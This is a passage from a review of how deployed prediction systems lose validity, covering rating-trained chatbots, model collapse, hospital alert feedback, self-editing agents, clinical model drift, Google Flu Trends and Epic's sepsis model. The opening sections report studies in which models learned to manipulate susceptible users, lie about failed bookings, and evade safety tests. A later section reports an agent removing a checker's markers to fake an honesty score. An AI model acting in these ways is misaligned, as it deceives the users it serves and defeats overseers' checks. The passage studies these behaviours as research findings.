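A chatbot's developer can train it on users' free thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paid comparisons. The users then become part of the loop, because the model can raise its score by changing what they believe or do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, other language models rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ratings. They repeated this until approval stopped rising. They used about 128,000 starting situations, and each conversation had only one or two turns.

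| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to return to a harmful habit | Encouragement | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | Hearing no bad news | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Having tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
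| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had behaved almost faultlessly in most of these situations. A different training method gave similar results in preliminary tests, as did Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The cause therefore seems to be the ratings, which no longer matched what was good for the user.

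Because real users would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible and gave each user a background description. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. The model could do this even when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

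Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98% approval and one that encourages everyone gets 2%, but one that gives each group what it approves of gets 100%. This behaviour is also hard to detect, because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of containing no susceptible user, and a benchmark that supplies no background descriptions may never trigger it.

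The safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into each round of training, up to three-quarters of the data, but the harmful behaviour hardly declined. The model did score better on safety tests, so the added examples made the problem harder to detect without solving it. They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version worked best in every task, and in the booking task the harmful behaviour became subtler, as the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on user ratings, and they showed none in the therapy-like task when only 2% of users were susceptible.

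The experiment measured the model's replies and written reasoning, but not its internal activity. In its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. These measurements do not show whether training distorted the model's representation of harm or left it intact and changed how the model used it. The model's proper advice to the other 98% of users favours the second explanation, since the model still had to distinguish proper advice from harmful advice. Researchers could test this directly by applying a probe for harmful advice before and after training, separately for the two groups of users.

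Real ratings also reward agreement, though less drastically. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views, and a logistic regression predicted the human choice from these labels. The regression was right 71% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being preferred, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

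A slight human preference can become a strong one in a policy. If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 56% of the time, the reward model should score it higher by log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With a divergence penalty of strength τ, the optimal policy under the reward model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales. If τ is 0.1, the odds of the agreeable answer rise by a factor of exp(2.4), or about 11, and its share goes from 50% to 92%.

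When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, because the model also rewarded other features. They then made a "non-sycophantic" version of the preference model by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was judging. Responses selected with this version were more truthful. Both versions had the same weights, so the model could already distinguish more truthful responses, but its usual scores made too little use of that ability.

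The main doubt about the simulation is whether real people respond as the simulated users did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested a milder version with human evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer. After training on human approval, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. This supports the basic mechanism, but the model knew nothing about the paid evaluators, so the study could not show any targeting of individuals. OpenAI's April 2025 release of GPT-4o exposed real users to a related failure. A laboratory loop also lacks the complaints and press reports that can lead a company to intervene, and its rounds follow one another much faster than releases do.

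### Training on text that models wrote

People publish text written by language models, and developers collect it to train the next generation. Sampling error can then accumulate. Suppose a fact appears in 1% of human texts, and each generation trains only on 100 texts written by the last. Even if the model reproduces the frequencies perfectly, the fact has a 37% chance of being missing from the first sample. Once it is missing, no later generation can learn it from the data. Common facts survive much longer, so the model's output becomes narrower as well as less accurate. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

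Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated model collapse in a language model of 125 million parameters in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned each generation on text from its predecessor and tested it on real text. When they discarded the original data, perplexity rose over the generations. When they kept a random 10% of the original data for each generation, performance declined only slightly.

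Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old internet when new text appears. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new data to the old. In linear regression, where the answer can be derived exactly, let c be the test error after one round of fitting. After n generations the error is

replacing: c × n

adding: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

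After ten generations, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with addition. It grows without limit under replacement but never exceeds 1.65c under addition. In experiments with small language models and with generators of images and molecules, replacement also led to steady decline, and addition prevented it.

Retaining real data thus prevents runaway collapse, but it does not make generated text as useful as real text. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) showed for a simplified model that even 1% of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use "collapse" to mean error that keeps growing, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean error that stops shrinking. A developer who keeps the human data can expect the second, milder problem. Filtering or correcting the generated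 text should help further, since it adds information from outside the loop.

These studies measured errors in outputs, not changes in internal representations. A model trained from scratch cannot represent a fact that is missing from all its data. But Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already been trained on a great deal of human text, so its earlier layers may have retained some of what it seemed to lose. Refitting the last layer on real text would help show how much remained.

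### Hospital alerts that change the outcome

A clinical model that prompts successful treatment can spoil its own future training data, because the records then make signs of danger look harmless. Hospitals can't reasonably test this by letting their models deteriorate.

Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the feedback loop in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. Using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health-care institutions, they trained models to predict death and acute kidney injury. They then changed the outcomes of some flagged patients, as if doctors had acted on the alerts, and varied how often doctors did so and how well the treatment worked.

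After a single round of retraining, the specificity of the model that predicts death fell by between 9% and 39%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. A new model for predicting death also lost between 8% and 15% of specificity when it was trained on data from a hospital already using the model that predicts kidney injury. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by between 1% and 28%.

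The researchers changed only the outcomes that the alerts would have affected, so the cause is clear. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the wide ranges reflect different assumptions about doctors and treatments, and a hospital seldom knows the true values in advance. Recording each alert and the doctor's response would make the problem easier to correct, because a developer could then separate patients who were never in danger from those whom treatment saved.

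In these simulations, the model's outputs changed because retraining gave it new targets. Vaid and colleagues measured performance, not internal representations, and their models worked on tables of clinical measurements. The inputs still described the patients correctly, but their relationship to the recorded outcome no longer held.

### Agents that update their own memory and tools

Some recent AI agents save notes on past tasks or rewrite the programs they use, then use the results in later tasks. This closes the feedback loop without training, because the agent's past outputs become part of its future input. The underlying language model usually stays frozen, so any loss of validity is brittleness to a context the agent has built itself.

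In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such agents change. A coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99% of harmful requests at first, but only 54% after it had accumulated a memory of its earlier work. In another example, a customer-service agent's records associated refunds with high ratings, and it began to offer refunds that customers had not asked for. Ratings had become a proxy for good service, as they did for Williams and colleagues, but here the behavior came from the agent's notes rather than its weights.

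An agent that can rewrite its own tools may also be able to alter how it is measured. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program, tests each new version and keeps the promising ones. Its success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate trial, they asked it to stop claiming that it had run tools when it had not. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect such claims, so the score no longer measured honesty.

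Both experiments ran in test environments, where nobody corrected the agent between tasks, and both measured behaviour without reading internal activity. Internal activity is fairly easy to measure in a frozen model. Researchers could give the model the same harmful request with and without the accumulated memory, apply one fixed probe for harmfulness in both cases, and fit a new probe if the old one failed. If a probe still detected the harm while the agent complied, the memory would have changed how the agent acts on what it represents. Deleting the memory should then restore the refusals at once.

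## Long-term observation of deployed systems

Records from systems in daily use are needed to measure how fast real models lose validity, since laboratory loops can only show that a mechanism works. Much of the usable evidence comes from hospitals, which often run the same prediction model for years without changing it. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman et al., 2023) notes that certification guidelines and ethical rules for trials often require models to stay fixed. Hospitals also eventually learn what happened to most patients, so researchers can compare an unchanged model's predictions with a long series of outcomes.

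But the outcomes arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the delays for four systems. The hospital knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks, so nobody could have measured a failure of the diagnostic model any sooner.

The definition of an outcome can also change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recounts that international guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016. A model trained on the old definition therefore predicts a condition that doctors now define differently. Treatment also alters outcomes, as in the simulation of hospital alerts. When an alert helps to save a patient, it looks like a false alarm in the records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on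 such records may remove useful signals from a model.

### Four unchanged systems in one organisation

Kopanitsa followed four systems in a large health-care organisation for 18 to 24 months. System A predicted whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis 6 to 12 hours ahead. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics, mainly from laboratory results. System D used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The models, their inputs and their alarm thresholds stayed the same throughout, because Kopanitsa excluded systems whose operators had retrained or adjusted them.

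The main measure was the calibration slope. To compute it, one converts each predicted probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a line:

log-odds of the actual outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

The slope is b. A slope of 1 means that risk rises as steeply as the model predicts. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and an intercept (a) of zero, the predictions compare with reality like this:

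| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% |

The order of the patients is still correct, so the AUC is no lower than it would be with a slope of 1. But a hospital that sends a doctor to everyone with a predicted risk above 15% would miss the patients in the second row.

The next table compares each system's validation before deployment with its performance from the seventh month of use on. The last column gives the slope expected from the lower AUC alone. It is not from Kopanitsa and uses the conversion from AUC to separation that Tsatsos applied to probes. The calculation assumes that the log-odds of patients with and without the outcome form two bell curves of equal and constant width.

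| System | AUC | Calibration slope | Slope expected from the lower AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 to 0.78 | 1.01 to 0.71 | 0.85 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.99 to 0.69 | 0.79 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 to 0.82 | 1.02 to 0.85 | 0.94 |
| D, outcome after a scan | 0.86 to 0.79 | 1.03 to 0.89 | 0.77 |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails early and silently while a model still ranks patients well. The early figures support this, since System A's calibration slope fell to 0.88 in the first six months while its AUC fell only to 0.81. Over the whole period, the contrast is weaker than it looks because the two measures use different scales. A fall in AUC from 0.82 to 0.78 means that the separation between the two groups of patients has shrunk by about 16%, which accounts for roughly half of the decline in System A's slope and about two-thirds of the decline in System B's.

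System D's AUC fell the most, while its slope fell by less than the lower AUC would suggest. A hospital could restore the calibration of all four systems by fitting a new line from scores to probabilities, but this would not improve their ranking. Recalibration would therefore fix much of what went wrong in System C, but not System D's main fault, which is poorer ranking.

No single measure would have caught every decline. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes a mandatory review when the calibration slope deviates by more than 20% or the AUC drops by more than 5%. Under these rules, System A would have needed a review because of its slope alone, System D because of its AUC alone, and System B because of both. System C would not have needed one.

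The intercept fell from about zero to −0.36 in System A and −0.41 in System B, but this change is harder to interpret because Kopanitsa does not specify how the study estimated the intercept. If the study held the slope at 1, as researchers sometimes do, −0.36 means that predictions were too high overall, and a patient with a predicted risk of 9% had an actual risk of about 6.5%. If it estimated the intercept and slope together, the same patient had an actual risk of about 12%. About 9% of System A's patients had the outcome, so it is unclear whether the system overestimated or underestimated risk for a typical patient.

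Some of the initial decline may come from going live rather than from ageing. *DEPLOYR*, a study of software for running models inside medical records, tested 12 models that predict laboratory results, without showing doctors the predictions. Their AUC was generally several percentage points lower in live use than on archived data. One possible reason is that some inputs in the archive were not yet available when the live model ran. The later decline in Kopanitsa's systems does not have this problem because it was measured between two live periods, over which System A's slope fell from 0.88 to 0.71.

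### Missing and late inputs

Kopanitsa also recorded how many inputs were missing when each model ran, how late the data arrived, and how the patients changed. A regression for each system related these measures to the calibration slope. In the table, −0.42 means that a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a slope 0.42 standard deviations lower.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
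|---|---|---|---|---|
| More missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Later data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Changed availability of features | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Changed frequency of the outcome | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Changed patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In Systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Patient demographics mattered least in all four systems. The result held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn: measures of missing, late and unavailable data explained a further 21% to 28% of the variation in performance, compared with 5% to 7% for measures of patient mix.

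This is useful for monitoring because a hospital can count missing inputs without waiting for outcomes. Kopanitsa reports that changes in these measures preceded the loss of performance, but does not include the coefficients of the lagged analysis, so it is hard to judge how much warning these changes would give. The regressions also rest on limited data, since each system supplies only 18 to 24 monthly observations and neighbouring months resemble each other.

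These associations also do not show that missing inputs caused the decline. When a hospital is full, nurses may record vital signs later, and doctors may transfer fewer patients because intensive care has no beds. Missing inputs would then become more common as System A's predictions became less accurate, even if the missing inputs had no effect on accuracy. To test for a direct effect, a researcher could take old records with complete inputs, delete the values that now tend to be missing, and run the model again. If the slope fell by a similar amount, missing inputs would be enough to explain the decline.

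The systems' own influence on care may also be a cause, which Kopanitsa did not model. System A gave ward teams a list of patients to consider for urgent care, and System B sent real-time alerts, while the other two only made their output available during diagnosis or reporting. Successful treatment of patients with high scores would lower both the slope and the AUC, and the slope fell most in A and B. But the share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1% in System A and between 6.4% and 7.0% in System B. Effective alerts should have reduced that share, unless the hospital was also admitting sicker patients. System A's outcome is also partly a doctor's decision, so an alert could either cause or prevent a transfer to intensive care.

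Kopanitsa is the paper's only author, the systems are anonymous and access to the data is restricted, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. Kopanitsa presents the paper as a conceptual and methodological contribution, not a definitive evaluation. The declines in all four systems are good evidence that unchanged models can deteriorate in use. They do not show how often this happens, because the paper does not report how many of the organisation's systems met the criteria for inclusion.

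### Models that stayed stable

Schinkel and colleagues found no such decline in a model that predicts whether a blood culture will show bacteria. It ran live in the emergency departments of Amsterdam's university hospitals from October 2021 to September 2022 and made predictions for 3,035 visits. Its average AUC was 0.78, within the 0.75 to 0.81 range of earlier validations. The period included 328 patients with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data, and the share of patients admitted to hospital fell markedly.

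The researchers used control charts, a manufacturing method that sets limits around the average based on the usual monthly variation and treats values outside them as unusual. Neither the AUC nor the Brier score crossed its limits. The AUC's limits must have been wide, because its monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. There were only about 250 visits a month, about 34 of them with a positive culture, so the monthly AUC has a standard error of about 0.05. A decline of 0.04, like System A's, could easily go unnoticed in any one month, though it would be easier to detect in an average over the year.

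The evidence on calibration is weaker. Schinkel and colleagues interpret the average Brier score of 0.10 as a sign of good calibration, but forecasting 13.4%, the actual rate of positive cultures, for every patient would have scored about 0.12. They did not report a calibration slope, so the study cannot rule out the kind of change Kopanitsa observed.

Doctors could not see the predictions, so the model did not influence treatment. This makes the study a good test of how the model ages without feedback, but it does not show what would happen in normal use. The model is meant to discourage unnecessary blood cultures. If doctors followed its advice, many low-risk patients would have no culture, and the hospital could no longer check whether its predictions for them were right.

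A model that predicts how long an operation will last also stayed stable. *Implementation and prospective performance evaluation of an intraoperative duration prediction model* followed it for ten months, including the annual change of academic staff, and found no measurable decline in accuracy. The model's average error was 27 minutes, about half that of the adjusted hospital schedule. An operation's duration is known the same day and its definition hardly changes, so this model faced fewer of the problems that affect predictions of disease.

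### Risk models through the pandemic

COVID-19 was a natural test of brittleness because it changed hospitals' patients and routines within weeks. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two German hospitals, then tested the six models, unchanged, on data from later years up to 2021. Like Vela and colleagues' study, it simulated deployment on stored records. Most of the researchers work for the models' vendor.

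The AUC of each model did not differ significantly between any two years. At the first hospital, a community hospital, the AUC for sepsis was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021. Over the same period, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert grew from 11.9% to 17.2%, although sepsis was no more common. Doctors would have received about seven alerts for every patient with sepsis in 2018 and about ten in 2021. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it is related to the growing number of observations in each patient's record. At the second hospital, which specialises in heart disease and diabetes, alert rates remained stable.

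Cabanillas Silva and colleagues nevertheless found no loss of clinical usefulness, which they measured as net benefit:

net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the predicted risk at which the model raises an alert. For sepsis at the community hospital, t was 2.67%, so about 36 false alerts equal one missed case in the formula. Five extra false alerts per 100 patients therefore count the same as about 0.14 missed cases. They hardly affect the result, though doctors who have to answer them might weigh them differently.

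The predictions for kidney injury stayed well calibrated, while those for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital departed from the observed rates among patients with high scores. Kidney injury was more common than the other two conditions, and its data covered more patients. To test whether either fact explained the difference, the researchers reduced the number of kidney patients and made the condition artificially rarer, but the model remained well calibrated. The difference more likely comes from how hospitals record each outcome. The study identified kidney injury by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, but took sepsis and delirium from diagnostic codes assigned at discharge, and coding practices can change. The predictions for sepsis and delirium may therefore have matched the actual illness as well as before while the recorded labels changed.

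A stable AUC can also hide a decline in performance when the outcome is rare. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* tested models that predict death after surgery, which occurred in about 1% of patients at one centre. During the pandemic, the AUC of one type of model was almost unaffected, but the trade-off between catching deaths and avoiding false alarms worsened drastically. At a 1% death rate, if a model catches 80% of deaths and wrongly flags 5% of survivors, about 14% of its alarms are correct. If it starts to flag 10% of survivors, only about 7% are correct. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it may change little even when the false-alarm rate doubles at the threshold in use.

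### Detecting a shift before the outcomes arrive

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful changes without waiting for outcomes. Their model predicts death within two weeks from the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A detector compares the distribution of the model's outputs over a moving 14-day window with that of its outputs on older data. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the detector triggers further training on recent records.

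The detector did not respond when two hospitals replaced their troponin heart test with a more sensitive version. It did respond when one hospital changed how many BNP and D-dimer blood tests it ran. After those changes, the model performed worse for several groups of patients, and its AUC for respiratory disease fell by 0.12. The invented infection model failed for a similar reason. The detector found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

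Updating the model when the detector found a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. The paper also reports that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model unchanged, but a gain that large is doubtful. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing, yet the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the groups of diseases for which the paper gives figures. A misprint or an unusual way of calculating the difference seems more likely. The study used only stored records, so the updated model never influenced the patients it was tested on.

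A detector that monitors a model's outputs can only find changes that alter them. If a new treatment halved deaths among patients who looked the same as before, the outputs would keep their old distribution while every prediction became too high. Conversely, an increase in very ill patients changes the outputs even if each prediction is still correct. Hospitals therefore need patients' eventual outcomes to confirm whether a shift did any harm.

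### Systems outside medicine

Companies that detect fraud, moderate content, recommend videos or host language models keep long records of what their systems did. Outsiders can't repeat Kopanitsa's analysis on those systems unless the companies publish monthly accuracy figures or release the records. If a company does neither, its customers can't tell whether the system is as accurate as it was at launch.

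The outcomes are also harder to interpret than in hospitals. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent, so its labels come mainly from payments it allowed. A content moderator's label is a judgement made under rules that the company can change. A video's watch time depends on how prominently the platform displayed it, as in Hardt's model of retraining. Fraudsters and spammers also adapt to whatever the system detects, much as malware writers do.

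For hosted language models, there is often no recorded correct answer, and the provider may replace the model without changing the product name. A user can send the same set of questions every month and compare the answers. This would reveal a change in the outputs, but not whether the cause was new weights, different hidden instructions or an added filter. It would also miss any loss of validity caused by people asking new kinds of questions.

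Even hospitals seldom publish their experience of maintaining deployed models. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, a paper on a model the Mayo Clinic has used since 2018, notes that authors typically acknowledge the problems of long-term maintenance without describing their own experience. Public archives, such as collections of Android malware, are a partial substitute because researchers can use them to test how their own models age on real data. These archives do not show how a commercial product performs when its operator maintains it.

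### Withholding some alerts

Long-term records can show that validity fell, roughly when, and what else changed at the time. They rarely show which part of the model failed, because hospitals usually store inputs, scores and outcomes but not the model's internal activations. A hospital that uses a neural network could save the internal vector with each prediction and refit the last layer once the outcomes are known.

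Records alone also cannot distinguish the effects of a model's ageing from those of its own influence. Fosset and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model's accuracy, monitoring patients' outcomes, and running trials that compare patients with and without the model. Only trials can reliably show whether the model caused a change in outcomes. Monitoring accuracy can miss a loss of benefit, for example when doctors gradually stop acting on alerts that are still correct.

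In one such trial, the model scores every patient as usual, but for a random 10% of those above the threshold, the software records the alert without showing it. Doctors give these patients ordinary care. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of a bad outcome for a group of patients. The table gives three possible results.

| Bad outcomes with the alert shown | Bad outcomes with the alert withheld | Interpretation |
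|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | The prediction is correct and the alerts help |
| 30% | 30% | The prediction is too high and the alerts have no effect |
| 25% | 32% | The prediction is too high and the alerts help |

If the hospital withheld no alerts, it would see an outcome rate of 30% in both of the first two cases and would probably conclude that the model had become miscalibrated. Lowering the predictions to 30% would be the right correction in the second case, but in the first it could stop some useful alerts. The patients whose alerts were withheld also provide better data for retraining, because the model did not affect their treatment.

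The main statistical drawback is the number of patients required. If 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and the hospital withholds alerts for 100 of them, the difference in the first row would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the effect. With 10,000 patients and 1,000 withheld alerts, the margin would be about 3 points. A small hospital might need years to collect that many cases, and the model could be further out of date by then.

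Withholding alerts is also hard to justify once there is good evidence that they save lives. A hospital can limit the risk by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It can also introduce the system ward by ward in random order and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. A third option is to compare patients on either side of the threshold, which requires no withholding. If the alert appears at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% should be nearly alike, so a sudden difference between their outcomes is probably due to the alert. However, this comparison does not measure the alert's effect on patients at 60%.

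In all these designs, doctors may carry habits from one group of patients to the other. A doctor who has learned from past alerts to look for early signs of sepsis will also look for them in patients without an alert. The comparison would then underestimate the model's total influence, and the withheld group would no longer show what the hospital was like before the model. Records from a silent period before launch, like the one in Amsterdam, provide a baseline without this influence, but it becomes outdated as the hospital changes.

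## Case reports of Google Flu Trends, a sepsis alert and GPT-4o

Outsiders without a company's records or a trial usually learn about a failure from an account of a single system. Three of the best-documented accounts concern Google Flu Trends, a sepsis alert sold by the software company Epic Systems, and an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each system relied on something correlated with what people cared about, and someone was eventually able to compare the two.

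### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate what share of American doctor visits were for influenza-like illness. Google built it to predict the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports of this share, which come out with a delay of about two weeks. Anyone could check an estimate once the CDC's report was out.

Engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that fitted best. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that this procedure was quite likely to pick up terms unrelated to flu. The engineers found some, such as searches about high-school basketball, and removed them by hand.

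Such close matches were possible because flu rises and falls in much the same way most winters, and so do many other things that people search for. If the 1,152 points had been independent, the best of 50 million random terms would have had a correlation of only about 0.16 with them. Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". It completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

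Google revised the model in 2009 and announced no further changes until October 2013. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that its estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues found that the model had already overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season, and that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They also compared the model with two simple alternatives on data not used to fit those alternatives.

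| Estimate based on | Average error (percentage points of doctor visits) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC reports and the time of year | 0.311 |
| Both together | 0.232 |

Adding the search data to the CDC reports cut the error by a quarter, so the searches still contained information about flu. Much of the error came from the readout, which converted searches into flu estimates. One week's error predicted the next week's, so Google could have corrected many of the errors by regularly comparing its estimates with the latest CDC reports.

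The reason the searches stopped matching the illness is less certain. The usual explanation was that alarming news coverage in the 2012–2013 season led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the estimates had been too high for two years and the model had handled earlier scares over bird flu and swine flu. They suspect changes Google made to its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, were closely correlated with the model's errors.

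Suggestions of this kind could easily cause an overestimate. If half of all flu searches each lead to one more flu search that Google has suggested, flu searches rise by 50% even though no more people are ill. Flu Trends used a fixed relation between illness and the relative frequency of certain searches, so the extra searches would have raised its estimate of flu.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone. It never published the 45 search terms that Flu Trends used, so outsiders couldn't rerun the model without the terms most likely to be affected. Even if the explanation is right, the estimates from Flu Trends need not have influenced anyone's searches, because the search engine's suggestions would have altered the data.

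Lazer and colleagues evaluated the 2013–2014 season, after Google's latest changes, in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. In *Twitter* (2014), a reply to other researchers, they stressed that not all big data projects share these problems. Their own comparison suggests that search data can usefully supplement official reports but is a poor substitute for them.

### The Epic sepsis model

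Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, several times an hour, so that doctors can act before sepsis sets in. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis.

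The alerts also added little to what doctors already knew. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients it missed anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The timing of onset matters a great deal because an evaluation that dates sepsis later counts more predictions as successes even though doctors had already begun treatment.

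Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect of this credit in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They scored each of 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university by the model's highest prediction up to a chosen moment. The strictest test used only predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

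| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalisations, so an alert in the last row was no more informative than picking a patient at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. The hypothetical infection model that relied on test orders had the same weakness. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and its AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers left out predictions made after doctors ordered a blood culture, which they often do when they strongly suspect sepsis.

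Earlier predictions also have less data to work with, so the loss of clues to doctors' suspicions explains only part of the decline. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is the better estimate of how much Epic's model depended on the orders. The method may also have made both models look worse than they were, because patients without sepsis had many more chances to receive a high score. Their median stay was 86 hours, whereas half of the septic patients met the criteria within about 5 hours.

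The model could fail even if nothing changed over time, because doctors' orders were a good sign of sepsis in the records of complete stays but were missing when a warning would have been useful. It also performed poorly outside Michigan. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that it caught 14.7% of cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

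Whether the alerts helped patients is still in dispute. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model. Epic's spokesperson replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had published evidence that patients benefited. Both could be right, since a poorly timed alert may still help in a hospital where nurses follow up every alert.

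### The revised sepsis model

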